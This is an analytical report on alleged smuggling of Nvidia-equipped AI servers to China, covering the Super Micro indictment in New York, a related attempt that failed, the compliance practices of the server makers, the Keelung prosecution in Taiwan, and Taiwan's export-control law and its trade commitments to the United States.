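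The papers didn't satisfy the compliance team for long. As orders grew, the team started audits and put shipments on hold until its questions were answered. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to remove the holds and undermine the audits. A hold was the company's best opportunity to end the sale, because it still had the servers.

Two thousand H100 servers need more than 20 megawatts even before cooling, so only a large data centre can run them. BIS guidance of May 2025 treats it as a red flag when a buyer can't show that it has enough power, cooling and space. Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for everything it was buying.

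He also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that Company-1's rented warehouse held thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's products, and that the real servers had already gone to China. They say one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

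An auditor who counts machines and reads serial numbers confirms only that the expected number of labelled boxes is in the room. The August audit also came three months after the $510 million of servers had left for China, so an honest result could have stopped only later orders.

The group allegedly used some of the same dummies again in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came for an end-use check. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the dummies on 18 December, the day before the visit. Prosecutors say the two men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. They also allege that Sun answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

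Super Micro presents itself as a victim. In Supermicro (2026), a letter to investors, Liang wrote that the men's schemes had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team. The dummies support his claim about the compliance team, because the men would not have needed thousands of replicas to deceive a team that was part of the plan. The holds and audits are harder for the company to explain, because its staff had seen enough to stop shipments, which then resumed.

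### Sales managers and the people who approve their sales

When a compliance officer refuses an order, the company loses the revenue at once and the sales department knows who decided. A wrong approval may not come to light for years, if ever. Sales managers' pay and standing usually depend on what they sell, so they have a strong reason to press for approval, while the officer gains little by resisting. Companies deal with this conflict of interest by giving compliance staff the authority to stop a sale and a way to raise concerns with senior people outside the sales department.

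Liaw's position would have made it difficult for a compliance officer at Super Micro to hold up Company-1's order. He was a founder and director who wanted the sale, and Company-1 was one of Super Micro's most valuable customers. Gerut reports that Liaw owned 2.6% of Super Micro. One of his siblings owned 11.7% of Ablecom and 8.7% of Compuware, two Taiwanese companies that are run by Liang's brothers and received about $983 million from Super Micro over three financial years. Prosecutors haven't accused either supplier of anything, but the holdings gave Liaw's family a second interest in Super Micro's growth.

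Chang's alleged role in the audits shows a more ordinary version of the problem. A head office across the Pacific will naturally ask the local sales office to help with an audit, because that office knows the customer and can arrange a visit. But the same office could lose the sale if the auditors find an empty warehouse. Super Micro's auditors could have avoided this conflict of interest by choosing the site, the date and their own escort.

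After the indictment, Super Micro promoted DeAnna Luna, its vice president for trade and sanctions compliance, to acting chief compliance officer. She had worked on export licensing and trade compliance at Intel and Teledyne Technologies, according to The National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026), and Super Micro advertised several more jobs in the field. Luna reports to the general counsel, Yitai Hu, who reports to Liang, according to Fortune (2026).

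That is a common arrangement, and a general counsel has professional duties that a head of sales doesn't. But it leaves the final decision to a chief executive whose family controls about 13.4% of the shares. Under its guidance on corporate compliance programmes, the Justice Department considers whether compliance staff have direct access to the board or its audit committee. That access would have helped at Super Micro only if staff could reach the independent directors, because Liaw sat on the board until the day after his arrest.

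In *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, calls the case a clear failure of self-policing and asks Congress for stronger due-diligence laws and more money for BIS. The indictment partly supports him, since the audits allegedly failed. But Super Micro already had most of the procedures that such a law would require, and the group allegedly prepared the same deception for a government inspector. A legal duty would probably do more good if it applied to held shipments and made the manager who released one personally answerable for the reason.

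### Two reviews by Super Micro's board

Super Micro's directors had investigated exports once before. In October 2024 its auditor, EY, resigned during an audit, saying it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it. The board appointed a special committee with a single member, Susie Giordano. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that she reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. She finished the review in December 2024, when Company-1 was already buying on a large scale.

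Giordano may not have looked at Company-1. The National Law Review says that the export part of her review largely concerned shipments that might have gone to Russia. She found weaknesses in documentation, tracking, training and compliance safeguards that mattered for the later case. She also recommended that the company replace its chief financial officer. Super Micro promised to act immediately, but he was still in the post 20 months later, so the board's adoption of a recommendation is not good evidence that the company will carry it out.

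The second review began in April 2026. Scott Angel, the lead independent director, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee, ran it with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners. They examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers who had bought restricted products. On 20 August the company published the result in Supermicro (2026), a press release of about a page.

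The review's findings are narrowly worded. It found no evidence that any *current* member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, which excludes Liaw, who had left. It also did not find that the company *directly* sold controlled products to *known* restricted parties or places. Company-1 was in Southeast Asia, and nothing in the case suggests that it was on a US restriction list, so every sale in the indictment could have happened without contradicting the second finding. The directors did not claim that the servers had stayed in Southeast Asia.

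Super Micro also said it had disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policy or its code of conduct. It didn't say whether they had dealt with Company-1. The board adopted all the recommendations for the compliance programme but didn't publish them. Gerut points out that the announcement left out a grand jury subpoena the company received in June and the detention in July of four employees in Taiwan, where prosecutors have a separate case. The announcement also didn't name Liaw. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein summed up its message to her as "nothing to see here".

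What *current* managers knew matters to investors, but it doesn't settle whether the company could be liable. Under a principle the US Supreme Court accepted in 1909, prosecutors can hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Liaw was a senior vice president when the servers were sold, and the sales brought Super Micro revenue. However, the indictment treats the company's compliance team as a target of the deception, and prosecutors consider a company's cooperation when deciding whether to charge it. BIS could also bring a civil case. If it could attribute Liaw's alleged knowledge to the company, the fine for $510 million of diverted servers could reach about $1 billion.

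Super Micro still faces other investigations and lawsuits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, has asked for documents about customers, including Company-1. Shareholders sued for securities fraud in March, and in October one of them sued directors and officers on the company's behalf, accusing them of enabling the scheme, according to Lotshaw (2026), *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*. On 13 November Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent with Singapore's inquiry into server purchases, and that Singapore had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with the American and Taiwanese authorities, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes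 alleged diversion*.

### The three defendants and the name of Company-1

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The plea is the first confirmation from inside the alleged scheme, though it doesn't prove anything against Liaw or Chang. EconoTimes, which dates the written agreement to 12 November, reports that Sun must give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and will be sentenced on 8 September 2027. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers can argue that he has an incentive to say what prosecutors want to hear, but the warehouse footage doesn't depend on his testimony.

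Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge. The court first moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, because his lawyer argued that documents the grand jury had subpoenaed from Super Micro might help the defence. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and remains at large. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so he may never stand trial in New York unless he leaves Taiwan.

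US prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, identified it as OBON Corp of Bangkok, which has links to Thailand's national AI programme. It also reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the final customers. Neither claim has been tested in court. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters could not reach OBON for comment, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*.

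If Bloomberg is right about OBON, an ordinary background check might have made the buyer look less suspicious, because a company with a part in a national AI programme has an obvious reason to buy AI servers. The warning sign was the number of servers, which was apparently far more than the company could house.

### An order that a seller's checks stopped

In the same month as the Super Micro indictment, US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China through buyers in Thailand. The published allegations don't mention an insider at the seller, and the men didn't get any servers. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes their alleged plan, drawing on court records.

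The three began working together in May 2023, and Kelly set up a group chat titled "GPU Partnership". In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. About 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The declared user was a company in Thailand.

The seller had been asking questions for months. In a June 2023 message quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, Kelly told the other two, "They just need more details about your company, customers, revenue". The men allegedly discussed answering such questions with fake company material. In March 2024, Zheng told Kelly to remove every reference to China from a message he had drafted to possible partners.

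The sale stopped after the purchase order and before any delivery. Gerut attributes this to the compliance controls of a company that she doesn't name, presumably the seller. On her account, a private company stopped the sale before the servers changed hands, which US agents could not easily have done in Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice says only that the deal "lost momentum", without saying who stopped it. In April 2024 English tried again with an order for 500 servers on behalf of a second Thai company, and signed a certificate naming that company as the end user, but that order also failed.

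The comparison with Company-1 is imperfect, because English's case never got beyond the order and Company-1's rests largely on untested allegations. English and his partners were strangers who wanted $170 million worth of machines in their first order and struggled to show that they had a business. Company-1 allegedly had two managers inside Super Micro who knew what the compliance team was asking and could speak up for the customer. Its orders also grew from a smaller base, so it had a sales history by the time they became enormous. Ordinary customer checks seem better at keeping out a new buyer with a weak story than at catching an established one with allies in the sales department.

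A refusal also has limited effect on the buyer. English came back six months later under another company's name, and he could have taken the order to a different server maker. Sellers that turn away a customer may report it to BIS, but they have no general duty to tell their competitors. Prosecutors brought their case about two and a half years after the first order failed.

### What Dell, HPE and Nvidia say they check

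Dell and HPE, which compete with Super Micro, use their contracts to make buyers responsible for much of export compliance. Dell's commercial terms say that customers buy for their own use and must comply with US export law. Dell has said that it requires resellers to follow export controls and may end its relationship with those that don't. HPE's standard terms also say that its products are for the customer's internal use, make customers responsible for any licence needed to transfer them abroad, and let HPE suspend performance where the law requires. These clauses give the seller grounds to act once it learns of a diversion, but smugglers will sign them too.

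According to the indictment, Super Micro did more than rely on a contract. It held orders, asked for proof of data-centre space and sent auditors to the warehouse. Dell and HPE may do the same, but neither publishes enough about its refusals and site visits for an outsider to compare the companies. HPE's machines have also figured in a smuggling case, the prosecution over the Florida company Janford Realtor. One of the alleged attempts involved ten HPE supercomputers with H100 chips, and Gerut reports that law enforcement stopped it.

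Nvidia is one step further from the final customer, since server makers buy its chips and then sell the machines. It told Gerut that its partners must commit to strict compliance and that its own due diligence had led to prosecutions. It also refuses service and support for diverted systems, and argues that this makes smuggling "a recipe for failure" because a large installation is hard to keep running without the manufacturer. The argument is somewhat convincing for a buyer planning to run thousands of chips for years. But if the Super Micro indictment is accurate, buyers in China still took $510 million worth of servers in three weeks.

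Nvidia has also tried to check customers through its partners. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia, and that at least one smuggler had already deceived a Super Micro inspection. The report came eight months before the August 2025 audit, so Super Micro's auditors had reason to doubt what they saw in a warehouse. After the Super Micro case, Nvidia reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers further (Chen 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

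Nvidia has its own conflict of interest, because it earns money on every chip whether or not the server stays at its declared destination. It announced a new compliance officer on 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in the House of Representatives about export controls. According to EconoTimes, the officer will report to both Huang and the board.

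## The Keelung prosecution in Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors can search offices and detain suspects in Taiwan, where US prosecutors can't arrest Steven Chang. In 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors used those powers against a different group. On 24 August the prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged eight people over 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer and more powerful chip than the H100. The office alleges that 74 of the servers reached China. A ninth person faces a related charge over money taken from a distributor.

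Two of the defendants were managers at Super Micro's Taiwan office and one is a manager at Nvidia's. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, which carries a Bloomberg report, calls this the first known prosecution of an Nvidia employee over chip diversion. Taiwanese officials said in May that their inquiry was not directly connected to the New York case.

### From a drug inquiry to Nvidia's office

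Taiwan's Coast Guard discovered the scheme while investigating drug smuggling. It found that a man named Yu, who ran a customs clearance company, was using false documents to declare AI servers for export, according to *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億* from the news site UDN (聯合新聞網). On 20 May 2026 investigators searched 12 homes and offices. The next day a Keelung court ordered the detention of Yu, a trader named Wang and the president of Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server dealer. 林 (2026), in *狂撈5.6億！搭載輝達高階晶片AI伺服器偷賣中國 3人收押禁見*, reported that the judge saw a risk that the three would flee or coordinate their stories.

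Investigators then looked at how Flying Tiger had bought such servers. On 29 June they searched Super Micro's Taiwan office, its distributor Albatron Technology and a data-centre company, Chief Telecom. The court detained Albatron's chief executive, Lu, and two Super Micro sales managers, Lin and another Wang. On 24 July the prosecutors searched the home and workplace of a suspect named Chang, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026). This Chang is the Nvidia manager, not the Chang whom US prosecutors have charged.

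Flying Tiger's head, who shares the surname Chen with its president, disappeared before the indictment, and Taiwan has a warrant out for him. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) identifies the eight people prosecutors did charge over the servers. 聯合新聞網's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* gives the sentences prosecutors are seeking.

| Defendant | Position | Alleged part | Sentence sought |
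|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Distribution manager, Nvidia Taiwan | Obtained Nvidia's approval while hiding problems with the buyer | 5 years |
| Lin | Sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Told the buyer how the review worked and contacted Chang for it | 5 years |
| Wang | Sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Discovered the sales to China and took a share | 5 years |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Found a Chinese customer | 5 years |
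| Chen | President of Flying Tiger | Signed the false end-user statement | 3 years |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | Made it look as though Flying Tiger rented a working server room | 3 years |
| Yu | Head of Chance See, a customs clearance company | Exported the servers with false papers | 1 year 6 months |
| Lu | Chief executive, Albatron | Bought the servers for Flying Tiger and advanced the money | Leniency |

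The sentences prosecutors requested depend partly on how the defendants behaved after their arrest. Lu confessed and cooperated. Prosecutors complained that the four for whom they want five years had a poor attitude, so those requests are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence against each of them.

### How an order for 130 servers passed a site visit

Nvidia and Super Micro had rules that should have stopped the sale. A Taiwanese buyer had to be on Nvidia's customer whitelist, state who would use the servers and for what, and promise not to resell them. Both companies' Taiwan offices and their parent companies then reviewed the order. For large orders, sales staff and technicians from both suppliers also had to visit the place where the servers would run. 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* reports this description of the rules from the indictment.

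Accounts differ slightly on what counts as a large order. Focus Taiwan and PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) put the threshold at more than eight servers, but the Chinese wording, 8台以上, normally means eight or more. Eight servers would usually contain 64 chips. *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a summary of the prosecutors' press release in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报, describes the rule as applying to servers bought at one time. Unless suppliers also add up a customer's orders, a buyer could avoid a visit by ordering a few servers at a time.

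Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger's two leaders began planning to resell AI servers in February 2025, and joined others in controlling a company in Japan that would make the servers harder to trace. The company got onto Nvidia's whitelist by means that prosecutors haven't disclosed. Flying Tiger didn't try to avoid review. In July Lin allegedly explained the review so that Flying Tiger could prepare its papers, and asked Chang to apply to Nvidia for an allocation. Albatron placed the order and advanced the money, which kept Super Micro from examining where Flying Tiger's funds came from.

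On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president completed a statement for Super Micro. He named his own company as the end user and Taiwan as the country of installation, promised not to export the servers to parties under US sanctions, and acknowledged that US export rules applied. He gave a server room at Chief Telecom as the location.

Two days later, Chang, Lin and Lu visited Chief Telecom with colleagues from Nvidia and Super Micro who, according to prosecutors, knew nothing of the plan. Flying Tiger allegedly passed off a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease, with Tsai's help. The space it claimed to rent had too little electricity and bandwidth for the order. An H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need 1.3 megawatts before cooling, and B300 servers draw more. Prosecutors say Chang knew of the problem and pressed Nvidia to approve the order before the review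 was complete.

The visitors came about four months before the first delivery, so they had no servers to count and could only judge whether the room and the documents suited the order. A signed lease and a written power allocation would have been better evidence than a quotation, though Tsai was the obvious person to ask at Chief Telecom.

A second visit might have worked better. Super Micro delivered 66 servers in January 2026, and Flying Tiger had allegedly exported all of them by the end of February. Anyone who visited Chief Telecom after that and before the next delivery in March would have found none of the 66 there, and Super Micro could have held back the 64 servers it delivered that month. The alleged dummies in the New York case suggest that a buyer can deceive inspectors on a later visit too, but that takes much more work than mislabelling a quotation.

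### Where the servers went

Flying Tiger's original buyer couldn't pay after the first two servers arrived. The company feared losing its place on the whitelist if it didn't complete the order, according to UDN, so Lu introduced it to a customer in China. The trader Wang had another Chinese customer and asked his friend at Super Micro whether any servers were available. The friend looked in Super Micro's internal system, saw that Albatron had stock and realised that Lin was selling to China. He allegedly used this to demand a share for himself and Wang, and Lin agreed in order to keep him quiet.

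If that is how he found out, Super Micro's own records contained enough information for a sales manager to detect the diversion. Compliance staff with access to the same system and a reason to look might also have noticed it.

Prosecutors haven't publicly named the Chinese customers, whom the indictment calls A and B. These are the shipments that it describes:

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Route | Customer |
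|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Taiwan directly to China | A |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | B |
| 2 February and a later date that month | 24 | Through Indonesia | A |
| Left Hong Kong's transit route after 11 April | 8 | Through Japan, then Hong Kong | B |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | Intended for Japan | A |

Fifty servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. UDN's reports give different dates for the second February shipment, either the 12th or the 24th.

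The direct shipment is surprising because its papers listed no friendly country that might have reassured a customs officer. In May, prosecutors alleged that the group used false declarations to disguise swapped or relabelled goods, which may explain how the servers got through customs.

Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers, which Flying Tiger was sending to the Japanese company that had already received eight. They noticed irregularities and demanded a permit for strategic high-tech goods, which they could also have demanded when the first eight left. Yu allegedly applied with an attachment that he had pasted together from pages of Super Micro's website. The investigation became public before the trade authorities had issued a permit, and the Coast Guard seized the servers in May.

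The 56 servers probably also account for the figure of about 50 in press reports from May. Jacobs noted that month, in *Taiwan is cracking down on AI chip smuggling*, that it was unclear whether the servers had reached China. 林 had given the number as 50多台 ("fifty-odd") and described the servers as already smuggled. He valued them at more than NT$560 million, or NT$10 million each if there were 56. The figure could instead refer to the 50 that went through Indonesia, but "fifty-odd" is a strange way to write exactly 50, and Bloomberg later reported that the Coast Guard had seized 56 in May. The indictment was the first public mention of the 74 that had already gone to China.

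联合早报 reports that Flying Tiger made a profit of $21.2 million on those 74 servers after the cost of buying them, or about $287,000 each. If Flying Tiger paid about NT$10 million (a little over $300,000) for a server, its Chinese customers paid nearly double that. The two Super Micro managers received sales bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000.

### What the charges cover

Prosecutors charged all eight with breach of trust and forgery. Under Article 342 of Taiwan's Criminal Code, a person commits breach of trust if he manages another's affairs, acts against that duty, and so damages the other's property or other interests. He must intend either to gain unlawfully for himself or a third party or to harm the person he serves. The maximum sentence is five years. People who do not manage the victim's affairs, such as Yu and the trader Wang, can also be guilty if they take part in the offence.

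The legal victims are Nvidia and Super Micro. Prosecutors say the defendants undermined the companies' control over where their products go, hurt their reputations and share prices, and caused Taiwanese authorities to inspect all the companies' exports of such goods. The resulting delays allegedly made the companies liable for penalties to customers. Taiwan's courts have generally read "other interests" in Article 342 to mean financial ones, which may be why prosecutors alleged more than harm to reputation.

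The defence could reply that both companies earned money from the sale, and that the inspections and the fall in share prices happened because the sale was exposed. Prosecutors would then need to persuade the court that the breach caused these losses, or that losing control of the servers was itself a financial harm.

The forgery chapter of the Criminal Code covers several offences. Some involve documents made in another's name, and one involves knowingly making false entries in one's own business records. In May prosecutors suspected the first three men of using forged official documents and making false business records. For both offences they must prove that the document could harm the public or another person, but not that it caused an actual loss. Flying Tiger's end-user statement and the papers for customs are the obvious evidence.

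The ninth defendant, Ho, heads an electronics company and is a friend of Lin. He allegedly helped take about NT$39 million out of Albatron by issuing it four invoices for installing and configuring B300 servers, work his company never did. Prosecutors charged Ho, Lin and Lu with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, because Albatron's shares trade publicly. That offence carries three to ten years in prison, the heaviest penalty in the affair.

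Taiwan had no criminal offence that covered exporting AI servers to China, so the Keelung prosecutors relied on other offences, much as Singapore's authorities have relied on fraud law. In the Keelung case, the shipments are evidence that the end-user statement was false and a source of harm to the two companies. A buyer who made no promise about the servers' use, had no help from an insider and declared them truthfully would have committed neither breach of trust nor forgery, even if he sent them all to Shenzhen.

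The case therefore depends heavily on deception and the insiders. US prosecutors could treat the same direct January shipment as an unlicensed reexport and seek up to 20 years in prison, but they would need to get the defendants to the United States. The Keelung court can imprison people who live in Taiwan and confiscate the proceeds of crime. Collecting the $21.2 million may be difficult, because Focus Taiwan reports that the money went to Flying Tiger's head, who is still at large.

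### Nvidia's defence of its manager

Prosecutors say the defendants exploited suppliers with "rigorous internal control procedures", according to Taipei Times (2026). Super Micro largely accepts this account. It said its cooperation with Taiwan's authorities had led to the arrest of its two employees, whom it now calls former employees, and that it would keep improving its compliance programme.

Nvidia, the other supposed victim, disputes the charges against its manager. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, visited Taipei days after the seizure in May and said that Nvidia rigorously explained the export rules to its partners. He also called on Super Micro to strengthen its checks. After Chang's arrest, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and found "no indication that our employee knew" of a diversion by employees at other companies.

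Nvidia also told Taiwanese political officials that it disagreed with the case and believed Chang should not be under investigation, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The officials replied that they had no role in the case. Nvidia asked TSMC for advice, but TSMC declined to get involved. Nvidia said publicly that it had contacted the authorities to provide information they had requested and to look after its employee. A spokesman for the Keelung prosecutors said the office was unaware of any such contact with the government.

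Nvidia's view of Chang matters in court because the company knows his duties best. But it has a commercial interest in his acquittal, since a conviction would mean someone inside Nvidia had helped get the order approved. Prosecutors can pursue the case without the company's consent.

The dispute over Chang is mainly about what he knew in September 2025. Prosecutors say he knew the quotation wasn't a lease, and that he hid both Flying Tiger's lack of money and the fact that payment came from a Chinese company. A shortage of space could be innocent if the buyer planned to expand. When Bloomberg asked about other customers without enough room, Nvidia called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country an opportunity, "not a 'red flag' to be feared". A growth plan doesn't explain a hidden Chinese payment, so proof that Chang knew of one would damage him far more than the lack of space.

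At the first preparatory hearing, in October, Chang said that the charges misunderstood his job. He said that approval followed a set procedure and that many decisions weren't his alone, according to 聯合新聞網's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤：有一定程序非我說了算*. The indictment addresses part of this defence by alleging that the other reviewers relied on facts Chang had concealed from them.

The court held a second preparatory hearing in mid-November to identify the points in dispute. It had not yet reached a verdict. 聯合新聞網's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that Tsai denied any crime. He compared Chief Telecom to a landlord and said customers in the industry often move their servers.

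## Taiwan's export law and the plan to make chip smuggling a crime

Taiwan's main export law, the Foreign Trade Act, allows prison sentences for exporting sensitive goods without a permit. The Keelung prosecutors could not use this penalty because it depends on where the goods go, and for China it covered chipmaking machines but not chips. In a February 2026 trade agreement with the United States, Taiwan promised to bring its export controls closer to the American ones. In October the economics minister said that shipping restricted AI hardware to China would become a crime. By late November the ministry had not announced which chips the offence would cover or when it would begin.

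### Three lists

Article 13 of the Act requires exporters to get approval from the Ministry of Economic Affairs before sending strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) abroad. The regulations in Ministry of Economic Affairs (2023) govern this trade, and the ministry specifies in separate notices which goods, buyers and destinations the controls cover. It can change these notices without asking the legislature to amend the Act.

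The ministry's April 2022 notice defines the goods using five control lists, which cover dual-use goods and technology, military goods, and sensitive goods for North Korea, Iran and Russia. It also has a catch-all for unlisted goods that might help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. An exporter must presume that a sale carries this risk if it shows any of eight warning signs. For example, the buyer may have almost no business history, refuse routine installation or name a freight forwarder as the final recipient. Most of the signs resemble US red flags, but the US ones aren't limited to weapons of this kind.

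The list of buyers, known as the entity list, had more than 11,660 organisations and people by November 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. It had just over 10,800 after an earlier update described in WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*. It includes the Taliban, al-Qaeda, and companies in China, Iran and elsewhere. Taiwanese companies need government approval to ship anything to a listed party.

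In June 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs added 601 names, including Huawei and SMIC, to its export control list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods export entity management* (2025). The ministry didn't announce the change. The new names appeared on its website on a Saturday, and it confirmed them the next day after Bloomberg reported them, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025). The update also covered Huawei units in Japan, Russia and Germany.

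Taiwan had never put China's leading technology companies on the list before. TSMC had already stopped supplying Huawei, so the listing mattered more to the Taiwanese firms that build chip plants or supply them with materials and equipment. According to Taipei Times, Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several such firms were helping Huawei with a network of plants in southern China.

The list of restricted places contains Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and mainland China. For China, the restriction covers only 12 kinds of equipment for processing silicon wafers, such as lithography machines, etching machines and ion implanters. All other strategic goods bound for China follow the rules for unrestricted places.

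*China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) describes a ministry proposal to treat China as an unrestricted area except for the same 12 kinds of machine. Focusing on equipment made sense then for a government worried about China's technology, because chips were an ordinary export and a factory could use one lithography machine to make chips for years. Limiting the exception to machines looks odd now that a single server can cost NT$10 million and its processors are among the goods China finds hardest to make.

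### Why a server sent to China fell outside the offence

Under Article 27, a person who exports strategic goods to a restricted area without a permit faces up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum fine is now NT$3 million (about $95,000), up from NT$1.5 million in 2012, according to Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework*. The ministry can also impose administrative fines and suspend or cancel a company's registration as an importer and exporter.

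These are the results for four shipments that leave Taiwan without a permit.

| Shipment | Did it need a permit? | Could the exporter go to prison under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| An etching machine to any company in China | Yes | Yes, for up to five years |
| Listed strategic goods to Iran | Yes | Yes, for up to five years |
| An AI server to Huawei in China | Yes, because Huawei is on the entity list | Unclear |
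| An AI server to an unlisted company in China | Yes, if the server was a listed good or the sale showed a warning sign | No |

The third answer is unclear. Law.asia includes prison among the possible consequences of an unapproved sale to a listed entity, but the 2022 notice applies the rules for unrestricted places to everything sent to China except the 12 kinds of machine, with no exception for listed buyers. Someone who had sold servers to Huawei could cite that wording in their defence.

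The fourth answer applied to the Keelung defendants if their two unnamed Chinese customers weren't on the entity list. Taiwanese customs officers demanded a strategic-goods permit for the last 56 servers, so AI servers could evidently need one already. But under the Act, prosecutors couldn't seek prison for sending them to an ordinary Chinese company without a permit. The ministry could fine the exporter or cancel its registration, which would do little to deter a trading company set up for a few shipments.

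The same exception weakened Taiwan's control over goods in transit. Strategic goods that pass through a Taiwanese port, bonded warehouse or free-trade zone on the way to a restricted area need an advance permit. Because China counted as restricted only for the 12 kinds of machine, the requirement didn't apply to foreign-made servers passing through Taiwan to China.

### What Taiwan promised the United States

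The United States and Taiwan have no diplomatic relations, so the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* on their behalf. Article 5.2 covers export controls, and nearly all its duties fall on Taiwan.

The agreement requires Taiwan to issue additional regulatory measures to prevent the diversion of advanced semiconductors, related equipment, machine tools and advanced computing items to "covered nations". It takes that term from a US defence procurement statute, where it means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

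The agreement also requires Taiwan to align its controls with those of the United States, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule", but doesn't explain what this would involve. Washington needs the rule to control goods made abroad, whereas Taiwan can already control goods leaving its own ports. Alignment could mean only that Taiwan would control the same chips for the same destinations. It could also mean that Taiwan would punish a buyer in Malaysia who resold a Taiwanese server to China. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reports that the ministry plans to align its regulations with the US rule, but the announcements so far have concerned only exports from Taiwan.

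Taiwan must be able to take "both administrative and criminal enforcement actions against export control violations and smuggling violations". It must also begin legal reforms that would allow catch-all controls for national security in general. These would fill a gap in the current system, whose catch-all concerns weapons and would be hard to apply to a Chinese internet company that wants servers for a chatbot. Taiwan must also consult Washington with a view to restricting Taiwanese nationals' dealings with parties on the US Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists, but it doesn't have to copy those lists.

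In return, the US government "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The agreement expressly allows the US to terminate it and restore the old tariff if Taiwan signs a new free-trade or digital-trade agreement with a covered nation, but doesn't list weak export enforcement as a ground for termination. A general clause lets either side respond to a breach under its own law, after consultations "when practicable".

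Taiwan isn't legally bound by any of this yet. The agreement takes effect the day after the two sides notify each other that their internal procedures are complete, and the Taiwanese government is waiting for Washington to settle the tariff before sending the agreement to the legislature. After the tariff's original legal basis lapsed, the US government began re-establishing the tariff under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. In late November it proposed a 15% rate for Taiwan, the same as in the agreement, according to 聯合新聞網's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看* (2026). The US hearing is due to begin on 25 January 2027. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun expects a final report in January or February and says Taiwan's government will then submit the agreement, 聯合新聞網 reports.

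### The reform from June to November 2026

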